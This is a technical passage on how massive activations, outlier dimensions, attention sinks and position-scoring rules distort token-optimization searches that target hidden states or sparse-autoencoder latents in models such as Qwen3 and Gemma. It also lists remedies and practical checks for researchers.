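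Naihin and Stambler tried a compromise between raw and normalized scoring. Their encoder multiplies the cosine by the state's length raised to a power $a$:

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\lVert h_c\rVert^{a}\cos(h_c, e_i) + b_i$$

Here $h_c$ is the state after subtracting the decoder's bias, and $b$ and $a$ are learned. The score is an ordinary dot product when $a=1$ and doesn't depend on length when $a=0$. In training on Qwen3-8B, $a$ settled at about 0.26, so making a state four times as long raises the score by only 43 percent. When each latent could have its own $a$, none went above 0.5.

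These SAEs reconstructed hidden states as well as standard ones did, and their best single latent identified a labeled concept with 81 percent accuracy, compared with 67 percent for the standard SAEs. But the standard SAE was better at detecting sentiment, so a hidden state's length may sometimes carry useful information. Many of the standard SAE's other latents seemed to respond mainly to length. Those with no counterpart in the new SAE fired 22 times as often on the longest quarter of hidden states as on the shortest quarter. A search that maximizes one of these latents could return texts that have nothing in common except long hidden states.

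A passage whose activation the publisher has listed is a useful check before running a search on any released SAE. If the computed activation doesn't match the listed value, the search is probably applying the wrong rescaling or reading the wrong point in the model.

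## Massive activations in the target vector

In Qwen3-8B, a single coordinate of a hidden state can reach 17,664 while the median size of the coordinates in the same state is about 3. A squared error or cosine over the whole state then depends almost entirely on that coordinate.

By a common definition from 2024, an activation is massive if its value is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in its hidden state. Massive activations occur at only a few token positions, whereas an outlier dimension is large at nearly every position. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) searched eight models for last-layer coordinates whose typical value, over 50,000 texts, was among the largest 1 percent of all values in that layer. They found between 4 and 38 in each model, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates.

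If an outlier dimension equals exactly 50 in every hidden state, it doesn't change rankings by squared error or projection, because it cancels out of the squared error and adds the same constant to every projection. In a cosine, it adds 2,500 to the dot product and to both squared lengths, which pushes all the cosines towards 1.

A massive activation can distort even a projection, because swapping a token can make the activation appear or disappear. A random direction of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions has a weight of about 1/64 on each coordinate, so a value of 17,664 raises or lowers the projection by about 276. The ordinary coordinates together typically contribute about 5. In a model where full stops can carry massive activations, a search could greatly raise its score by putting a full stop at the position whose activations it reads.

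### How a model writes and removes them

Sun and colleagues traced massive activations, which they call spikes, through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write them, usually feed-forward blocks. For a token that gets a spike, the SiLU function in a gated feed-forward block returns almost exactly its input, so the block multiplies two linear functions of the same vector. For the coordinates that spike, the result is close to a square:

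$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalized state, $s$ is a unit vector, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant for coordinate $k$. In Llama 2 7B, the normalized state has a squared length of 4,096, so its squared projection onto $s$ is about 1 if it points in a random direction and 4,096 if it points exactly along $s$. All the affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together in nearly fixed proportions.

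The residual stream then carries the spikes forward. Middle blocks usually add values to these coordinates 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spikes, so the spikes barely change. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel the spikes by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

| Model | Total blocks | Blocks that write spikes | Blocks that cancel them | Hidden states with spikes |
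|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 | after layers 2 to 30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70 and 72 | after layers 7 to 34, possibly 35 |

Each layer contains two blocks, so block 14 is the feed-forward block of layer 7. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that spikes first appear at layer 7 in the smaller Qwen3-4B.

In Llama 2 7B, the state is free of spikes only after layers 1, 31 and 32. Qwen3 8B has six early layers without spikes. To avoid spikes with a target in the middle of either model, a researcher has to exclude the affected positions. If a score sums squared errors over several layers and includes a spike position, the layers with spikes can outweigh all the others.

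Once a spike appears, the hidden state at that token is nearly the same for any input. Shi and colleagues compared prompts from different tasks and found that the state's length and direction barely varied in the middle layers. A close match to such a state is therefore little evidence that the search has found similar text. The theorem that different prompts have different states still holds, but the differences are tiny compared with the spike.

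### Sizes in current open models

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 models on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens in total. The table gives the largest value they list for some of these models and the median absolute value in the same hidden state:

| Model | Largest value | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
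| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,850 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,630 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,620 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |

Of the 24 models, 20 meet the survey's criteria for massive activations. Three of the other four are Qwen3.5 models with fairly small values. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reaches 7,968, but its other coordinates are too large for the ratio to pass 1,000.

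Gemma 2 2B matters most here because so many token searches have used it. The survey counts it among the 20, although the listed values give a ratio of only 59. Perhaps another token in the same layer meets the definition. Spikes with a ratio of 59 would distort a search much less than those in Gemma 3 27B, so a method that works on Gemma 2 2B may fail on newer models.

Larger models in a family usually have larger spikes, but model design matters more. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, and its peak is 23 times lower than that of Qwen3-32B, which uses all of its weights for every token. The survey has only two such pairs, so other differences in training could explain the gap.

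Some recent designs seem to lack massive activations. Qiu and colleagues found a maximum activation of 38.5 in Qwen3-Next, which has learned gates on its attention output. The model still has an outlier dimension, coordinate 1572, so removing massive activations doesn't necessarily make cosine similarity reliable.

The evidence on GPT-OSS conflicts. Qiu and colleagues report no massive activations at real tokens and attribute this to the model's learned attention sinks, which let attention go somewhere other than the first token. But the survey found values above 43,000 in gpt-oss-20b. The hundredth-largest value is still 42,240, so these values don't come from a single outlier token. Anyone searching this model should first measure its activations at the intended layer and position.

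Models that mix full attention with linear attention, which takes less compute, have a different pattern of spikes. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that spikes peaked just before each full-attention layer in 12 public models, including Qwen3.5. This suggests that Qwen3.5's spikes are smaller than usual but not absent.

How far the spikes fall between these peaks depends on how often full-attention layers occur. In test models with 1.3 billion parameters and full attention in one of every twelve layers, the average spike height between peaks was 7 to 27 percent of the lower neighbouring peak. With full attention in one of every three layers, it was 78 to 93 percent. Reading activations halfway between two full-attention layers of a hybrid model can therefore help, but only if those layers are far apart.

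A language model can predict text well without large spikes. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with several designs. Adding a normalization step to the output of each block lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and a learned gate for each attention channel lowered it to 202. Neither change made the model worse at predicting text. But Gemma 3 also normalizes the output of its feed-forward blocks, and it has the largest spikes in the survey. A normalization layer's learned gains can make the values large again, so a researcher can't tell from the design alone whether a model is safe to search.

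### A three-coordinate example

Suppose the target is $(100, 3, 4)$, where the first coordinate is a spike and the others hold the ordinary content. Candidate A is $(100, -3, -4)$, which matches the spike but reverses the ordinary content. Candidate B is $(80, 3, 4)$, which keeps the ordinary content but has a smaller spike.

| Candidate | Squared error | Cosine | Cosine without the first coordinate |
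|---|---|---|---|
| A: (100, −3, −4) | 100 | 0.9950 | −1 |
| B: (80, 3, 4) | 400 | 0.9999 | 1 |

Squared error ranks A first, because a 20 percent error in the spike adds more to the total than reversing every other coordinate. Cosine ranks B first, but by only 0.005. In EPO with a penalty weight of 1, A would rank first if its average cross-entropy were 0.005 lower than B's, a negligible difference in fluency.

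The gradients are less misleading than the scores. Minimizing squared error means maximizing $-\lVert h-h^*\rVert^2$. At A, the gradient of this objective is $(0, 12, 16)$, so GCG would look for tokens that correct the ordinary content. It would still reject a swap that corrected this content completely but lowered the spike to 80. At an ordinary token such as $(0, -3, -4)$, the gradient is $(200, 12, 16)$, and the candidate lists would mostly contain tokens that seem likely to create a spike.

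The values for Qwen3-8B show how severe this could be in a real model. If its ordinary coordinates follow a normal distribution with the median in the survey, the squared error between two unrelated states is about 178,000, excluding the spike. A 2.4 percent difference in the spike alone produces the same error. Two states with the same spike but unrelated ordinary coordinates have a cosine similarity of about 0.9997.

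Rounding makes the problem worse. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. A cosine of 0.9997 stored in this format becomes exactly 1, so unrelated text can score the same as a perfect match. Near 17,664, neighbouring values are 128 apart, so an error of one step adds 16,384 to the squared error. Computing the score at higher precision would fix the cosine's rounding, but it can't restore detail the model has already rounded away.

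### A few dimensions can dominate cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed how much these values affect comparisons between hidden states. They split the cosine into one term for each coordinate,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for about 97 percent of the average cosine. In two late layers of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99 percent.

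A coordinate can make every cosine high without changing which pairs are most similar, so they also recomputed the cosines without the largest coordinates. With three coordinates removed from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained only 23 percent of the variation in the old ones, so those three had largely determined which tokens looked alike. Early layers did not have this problem, and an analysis with Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

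The "rogue dimensions" in this study include some that were large on average across all tokens and others that were especially large at the first position or at full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions.

Later measurements suggest that outlier dimensions usually distort squared error less than this. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest dimension accounted for an average of 9 percent of the total variance in hidden states, and the top five accounted for 19 percent. The largest dimension's share reached 17 percent in one model. A dimension's expected share of the squared error between two random tokens equals its share of the variance, so most of that error would usually come from dimensions outside the top five.

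Timkey and van Schijndel found that setting GPT-2's dominant coordinates to zero barely changed its predictions. But more recently, when Macocco and colleagues set last-layer outlier dimensions to zero in eight models, six lost between 4.7 and 19.2 percentage points of accuracy at predicting the next word. Removing an equal number of random coordinates never reduced accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In most of the models, the outlier dimensions helped to predict common words such as "the".

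### Remedies and what they discard

All the remedies below change the score, not the model. Researchers have tried several of them on word similarity, retrieval and comparisons between vectors. Their effects on a token search are inferred here from the formulas, not from experiments.

The table applies some of them to the three-coordinate example. Lower scores are better, and the third row uses assumed standard deviations of 20, 3 and 4.

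| Score | A | B | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared error | 100 | 400 | nothing |
| squared error without the first coordinate | 100 | 0 | whether there is a spike, and its size |
| squared error after standardizing each coordinate | 8 | 1 | the original scale of each coordinate |
| squared error along the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 100 | 0 | everything outside that direction |
| squared error after RMSNorm, without gains | 0.030 | 0.0005 | the length of the state |

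The simplest remedy for massive activations is to drop the coordinates where they occur. These coordinates have to be identified in the model under study, because *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found that three training runs of Pythia-410m had no top-three spike coordinates in common. Within one model, the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages, so a few texts should be enough to find them.

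A spike carries little information about a particular text, but it affects what the model does next. Su and colleagues deleted the four largest coordinates of the spike before each full-attention layer, and average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 22 to 64 percent relative to the unmodified model. A score that ignores these coordinates could rank a prompt highly even if it lacks a necessary spike, and later layers would then process the prompt quite differently from the target. The search can ignore the spike while comparing candidates, but someone should check that the final prompt has a spike where the target has one.

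Dropping outlier dimensions is riskier for a search that reads the last layer, because the score would lose some information about whether the model is about to predict a common word.

**Standardizing** keeps every coordinate but divides it by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$\sum_i\frac{(h_i-h^*_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The tokens used to estimate $\sigma_i$ matter a lot for massive activations. If the sample contains only ordinary tokens, the spike coordinate may have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 20. B's score in the example then rises from 1 to 400, while A's stays at 8, so standardizing makes the problem worse. Dividing by a small standard deviation can also amplify coordinates that are mostly noise.

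Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardized cosine against human ratings of word similarity. It was their most successful correction, improving agreement with the ratings in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant coordinates also varied a lot. Comparing the ranks of coordinates instead of their values helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing did. Ranking would be awkward in GCG, because a coordinate's rank doesn't change smoothly and so gives no useful gradient.

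In *Fusion Embedding* (2026), standardizing text vectors raised the share of searches that found the right item in the top ten from 47.5 to 59.0 percent. With the text model's normal input format, the gain fell to 3.3 points, so part of the original problem came from the earlier formatting.

**Whitening** also removes correlations between coordinates. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses a whitened cosine to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$:

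$$\cos_w(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}{\sqrt{(u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u)(v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v)}}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the hidden states, estimated from 600 states, plus 0.001 on the diagonal so that it has an inverse. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 600 states can vary in at most 599 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,497 others. The inverse gives a difference in any of those directions a weight of 1,000, compared with about 1 for a direction with a variance of 1. A search could then mostly match details that the sample was too small to measure. A much larger sample or a larger constant on the diagonal would reduce this risk.

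It is also hard to tell whether whitening has helped, because lower cosines alone don't show that the new score measures text similarity better. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found that whitening substantially lowered the cosines between random vectors in all seven models tested, however high they were before.

**Projecting onto a subspace** restricts the comparison to a chosen set of directions. One version removes the directions in which hidden states vary most. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this usually improved agreement with human ratings, but the result depended heavily on how many directions they removed. The method failed in GPT-2's last layer for every number they tried.

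Another version keeps only directions that represent a concept, such as a difference of means, but these directions can still contain a spike. Suppose a researcher averages Qwen3-8B's states over all tokens in two groups of texts, and the share of tokens with a spike of 17,664 is one percentage point higher in one group. The difference of means is then about 177 in that coordinate, which could easily exceed the real difference between the groups. Averaging only over tokens without spikes avoids this. The projection also discards everything else the original prompt contributed.

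**Scoring after normalization** puts B ahead of A in the example, but the spike still dominates the comparison because RMSNorm keeps the direction of the state. Learned gains can shrink particular coordinates, and they do for some outlier dimensions, but they do so less reliably for massive activations. In the small model that *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* examined, the gain on the largest coordinate was similar to the gains on other large coordinates.

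This score accurately represents what the next block receives, which at a spike token is a nearly constant vector with very little ordinary content. To recover the text, it may work better to read a later layer where the model has cancelled the spike, because the rest of the residual stream is still there.

### Evidence from searches without a correction

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* supports the idea that ordinary content survives in the residual stream. Its method recovered the input almost perfectly from GPT-2's last layer, and the paper describes no correction for large coordinates. The first token converged fastest, even though first tokens look almost identical to one another in GPT-2's middle layers. The researchers attribute this speed to the absence of earlier tokens, which simplifies the optimization.

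This continuous search had an exact match available, which minimizes squared error under any positive coordinate weights because every difference there is zero. Its success therefore doesn't show that uncorrected squared error ranks partial matches well. A token-swap search relies on that ranking until it reaches the answer.

Akar provides the closest evidence from token-swap search. For Qwen3-1.7B, the search used squared error at layers 10, 13, 16 and 20, again with no correction described, and the resulting suffixes almost always produced German answers. The activation survey lists a peak of 14,208 for this model, so search can still work in at least some parts of a model with large spikes. The search used activations at the tokens between the user's text and the reply, which may not have had spikes. Recording the largest coordinates at those tokens would show whether the search succeeded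 despite spikes or avoided them. Repeating the search with those coordinates left out of the score would test the simplest remedy.

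## Which token positions are scored, and the attention sink

A twelve-token prompt has twelve hidden states at each layer, so a search that maximizes the projection onto a direction or the activation of a latent needs a rule for turning twelve values into one score. The rule affects which text the search returns and how much an abnormal position, such as the first position in most language models, can distort the score.

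### Four ways to combine positions

Let $s_i$ be the value at position $i$ of an $n$-token prompt, such as a projection or a latent's activation. For matching, let $h_i$ be the hidden state at position $i$ and $h_i^*$ its target.

| Score | Formula | Positions that supply a gradient | Text it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| last position | $s_n$ | the last one | a trigger at the end |
| maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | the one with the highest value | one strong trigger anywhere |
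| mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | all, equally | a feature that stays active throughout |
| every position | $-\sum_i\lVert h_i-h_i^*\rVert^2$ | all, in proportion to their error | the original text in its original order |

Because attention is causal, a token can affect only its own position and later ones. When a search maximizes the highest activation across positions, tokens after the peak therefore have no influence on the score. A fluency penalty may still shape them, so they can look meaningful. Readers should locate the peak and give little weight to the tokens after it.

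Published descriptions don't always specify which position was scored. Thompson and colleagues don't state it for neurons in Pythia-12B, but most of their strongest prompts for the "example" neuron end in "example" or something close to it, which suggests that they scored the last position.

The maximum and the mean can favour very different texts. Suppose only one token in a 36-token prompt activates a latent, at 36. The prompt's maximum is 36 and its mean is 1. Another prompt that keeps the latent at 5 throughout has a maximum and mean of 5, so the mean ranks it first. A search on the mean can reach a high score with text that stays on one topic or repeats a word.

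*ContextBench* tried both the maximum and the mean activation as targets and found that the mean worked worse. Within the permitted range of fluency, EPO beat the top corpus examples on about 95 percent of latents with the maximum, but on 67.3 percent with the mean. For EPO-Inpainting, the share fell from 96.9 to 50.0 percent. The corpus examples often had fairly low means, which should have made them easier to beat. *ContextBench* also preferred the maximum because Neuronpedia collects examples by their maximum activation.

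The rule also matters for searches on two latents. Suppose the latents respond to different words and can't both be active at one position. A search that takes each latent's maximum separately could still succeed by placing the two words next to each other, but this would show only that one text can contain both words.

### A latent that fires on one word

Scoring the last position works well when the prompt length is fixed. It causes problems for a search that builds a prompt by appending tokens, because each new token becomes the one scored.

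Cardoso and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical latent that fires only on the token "foo". Once the prompt ends in "foo", appending any other token drops the score to zero, so the search keeps adding "foo" and produces "foo foo foo". A better prompt might contain a single "foo" after more suitable words, but an append-only search can't change earlier tokens.

ADAPT avoids this by also inserting tokens in the middle of the prompt, choosing ones to which the model assigns a high probability there. "Foo" can then stay at the end while the context before it improves. This example explains a design choice and isn't an experimental result. BEAST, the append-only method in the same benchmark, should be prone to this drift, but the published comparison doesn't show how often it happened.

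Using the maximum would solve only part of the problem. Appending an ordinary word would no longer lower the score, but it also couldn't raise the activation of the "foo" before it. The score would improve only if the search added another "foo" later and the longer context gave that one a higher activation.

### Why the first token attracts attention

For the token at position $t$, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors $v_i$ that it derives from the positions so far:

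$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}v_i,\qquad \sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}=1$$

The weights have to add up to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. An attention sink absorbs the excess weight with little effect on the head's output. If 90 percent of the weight goes to a token whose $v_i$ is almost zero, all the other tokens together contribute only a tenth of what they otherwise would. Qiu and colleagues interpret sinks this way and cite earlier findings that sink tokens have unusually short value vectors.

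The sink is usually the first token, which is also where massive activations, or spikes, usually occur. Sun and colleagues explain the overlap by noting that the first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. In early layers, this pushes almost any first token towards the direction that triggers a spike. In all seven models they tested, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced spikes when placed first.

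After normalization, the spiking state is nearly constant across prompts, so the token's key, which determines how much attention the token receives, is nearly constant too. Heads can learn to rely on this key as a default. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that sinks appear one layer after the spikes.

### Sinks without spikes, and spikes without sinks

Sun and colleagues also showed that the two can occur separately. For their 7-billion-parameter test models, they measured both the largest activation and the sink ratio, which is roughly the share of attention heads that focus heavily on the first token. The models in this table predicted text about equally well:

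| Change to the standard model | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| normalized block outputs, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| a function similar to tanh instead of normalization | 61.0% | 153 |
| training loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| a learned gate for each attention channel | 4.5% | 202 |

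The second and third models have many sinks but no large spikes, while the fourth has a huge spike and relatively few sinks. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help a model focus on nearby text, which matters less when the model trains only on predictions with a long context.

Evidence from a trained model is more mixed. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one coordinate of the first token's state in Llama 3.2 1B, just before the feed-forward block that creates the spikes. Pushing this coordinate far enough below zero removed the spikes, and the first token's average share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46.

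Some of the remaining 0.46 is unavoidable, because the earliest tokens have few other positions to attend to. With perfectly even attention, the first token of a ten-token sentence would still receive an average share of 0.29. So part of the sink probably remained without the spikes, but the experiment covered only ten sentences and one layer.

Spikes are a more direct problem for a token search than sinks, because the score comes from hidden states and a sink without a spike may have an ordinary hidden state. Looking only at attention patterns could also miss a spike, as in the fourth model in the table.

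### A fixed start token

Many models expect a special start token before the text. A search leaves this token alone, and causal attention prevents the later tokens from affecting it. If $h_0$ is its hidden state at some layer and $x_j$ is the embedding at any searched position $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial h_0}{\partial x_j}=0$$

The state $h_0$ may contain a very large spike, but it is the same for every candidate prompt. How much the spike matters depends on the score.

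When a search scores only the last position, the start token isn't part of the score. When it matches states position by position, the start token's error is zero as long as the target text began with the same token. If a researcher has added a steering vector at every position, the start token contributes a constant error that no swap can reduce. This makes the final result look worse than it is but doesn't change the ranking of candidates.

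Taking the maximum over positions can fail completely when the start token is included. Suppose a latent has a value of 60 at the start token and 25 at the best position in the prompt. A swap that raises the 25 to 50 leaves the score at 60. The gradient is also zero until some candidate exceeds 60, just as it is for an SAE latent below its threshold.

In a mean of separate values, the start token adds $s_0/(n+1)$. For prompts of a fixed length, this term is constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient or the ranking. But it can make the reported mean misleading. If $s_0$ is 1,000 and 36 searched tokens average 5, the overall mean is about 31.9. Doubling the activation of every searched token raises the mean only to about 36.8.

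If the search can delete tokens, the start token's contribution can reward it for doing so. Shortening a prompt from 15 tokens to 8 raises that contribution from 62.5 to 111, even if the remaining text is no better. A negative $s_0$ would favour longer prompts instead. Cardoso and colleagues let EPO vary its prompts between 8 and 15 tokens, but they avoided this problem by scoring the last position.

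Averaging the hidden states before comparing them is worse. Suppose the start token has a single large coordinate of 1,000, and the average of the ten tokens after it has length 20 in other coordinates. In the average over all eleven positions, the start token contributes a length of about 91 and the text about 18. Two prompts whose texts point in orthogonal directions would still have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

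*ContextBench* doesn't state whether its means include the start token. Its normalized means range from −237 to 651 even among fluent prompts, far more widely than its normalized maxima. Such values could come from counting the start token in the search's mean but not in the corpus mean, or from dividing by a corpus mean close to zero.

### When the first searched token becomes the sink

Qwen3-4B has no start token, but Shi and colleagues found that whatever token comes first still gets massive activations. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave Llama 3.2 1B five random tokens without a start token. In one sequence, only the first token, the Czech word "stejně", had them. The same thing will happen if a researcher forgets to add the start token to a model that expects one.

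The search can now change the token that carries the spike, so the gradient for that token is no longer exactly zero. But most swaps barely change the state, and a maximum at this position is almost as uninformative as before.

Some tokens don't produce a spike in the first position. Sun and colleagues counted 300 of them in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary and 2,477 in Qwen2.5 7B's. Most are rare characters from scripts with little training data. If the spike lowers the mean score, putting one of these characters first could raise the score more than adding any text related to the feature. The resulting prompt would begin with a strange character that seems important but only prevents the spike.

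Putting a short fixed text before the searched tokens avoids this. The first token of the fixed text carries the spike, the text's states are the same for every candidate, and the score can exclude them.

### Could a search create a new sink?

Sun and colleagues found that full stops and newlines can behave like first tokens. In early layers, many attention heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, so they are almost as isolated as a token with nothing before it. A search could therefore create a spike in the middle of a prompt by inserting a delimiter.

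Repetition is another possible cause. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama 2, the hidden states of a repeated word grow longer with each repetition, until they are about as long as the start token's. The repeated words also draw attention as a sink does. Setting a few neurons to zero greatly shortened the hidden states of both the repeated words and the start token, so the same mechanism seems to make both long.

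Repeated tokens can create an attention sink because of how the first attention layer averages. If every token so far is the same, each has the same vector $v$, and any weighted average of these vectors is also $v$. The layer therefore gives the last token in a long run the same output as a token on its own, which is how the model identifies the first token. Text before the run interferes with this, but less as the run gets longer. Yona and colleagues also created sinks with clusters of similar tokens, so a filter for exact repeats wouldn't catch every case.

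This makes the drift towards "foo foo foo" more worrying. The search may start repeating a word because the latent responds to it, then score even higher because of a spike unrelated to the word's meaning. But short runs of repeats may not create a full sink. Yona and colleagues used hundreds of repetitions in their main demonstrations, while the searches described here use 8 to 36 tokens. With a start token and eleven repeats, the start token would still receive a twelfth of the attention if all positions counted equally.

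Thompson and colleagues, Cardoso and colleagues, and *ContextBench* don't report a search that created a sink. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because they don't describe checking for one.

### Odd first tokens caused by the fluency penalty

The fluency penalty can also produce strange text in the first position, which is easy to mistake for the effect of an attention sink. When researchers ran their variant of EPO on SAE latents of Gemma 1 2B, word fragments such as " increa", " secon" and " maneu" kept filling the first slot. The researchers traced the fragments to the penalty, as Gemma assigned them unusually high probability after the start token.

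EPO's penalty includes the cross-entropy of the first token given the start token. If a fragment has a probability of 10 percent in that position and an ordinary word has 0.01 percent, the fragment's cross-entropy is lower by $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. Averaged over a 20-token prompt, this improves the fluency term by about 0.35, which counts as much as 6.9 units of activation at the highest penalty weight of 20.

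The search also used the model's predictions to propose new tokens, which could have caused the same problem. But the fragments remained when the researchers turned off these proposals, because the penalty was still lower for fragments.

To fix this, they began every prompt with Gemma's usual chat prefix, which consists of the start token and a marker that opens the user's turn. The model then predicted more sensible first words, although they still weren't very varied. As a side benefit, the prefix keeps the searched text out of the first position. But it also changes the context, and a latent may respond differently to a chat message than to the same words in a web page. A fair comparison would give corpus examples the same prefix.

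Another option would be to leave the first searched token out of the fluency penalty. The token would still have to make the following words predictable, but its own probability would no longer affect the penalty.

### Checks for a search

The start token and any other fixed text, such as a chat prefix, should stay in the model's input but be excluded from any maximum or mean over positions. Removing the start token from the input would only make the first searched token the attention sink. For a matching search, the target states should come from a run with the same start token and prefix, so that the states at those positions are identical and cancel.

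It also helps to record which position produced the score and the norm of the hidden state there. If ordinary tokens at that layer have norms of 80 to 120 and the winning one has a norm of 2,000, the search has probably found a spike. Replacing a nearby delimiter or repeated word should then sharply reduce both the norm and the score. A normal norm doesn't rule out a sink, so if the result still looks suspicious, the attention weights are worth checking.

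An SAE trained without start tokens may give extreme latent values on them, because their states are so unlike the ones it was trained to reconstruct. An SAE trained with them may have latents that respond to little else. *ContextBench* describes how its Gemma and Llama SAEs were built and trained, but not how the training handled start tokens. It is therefore safer to run each SAE on the start token alone and check which latents are active and how well it reconstructs the state.

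In feature databases, too, a listed maximum may or may not include the start token. Researchers can test this by running the passage they use to check an SAE's rescaling both with and without a start token. If only one version reproduces the listed values, the search should use that version.
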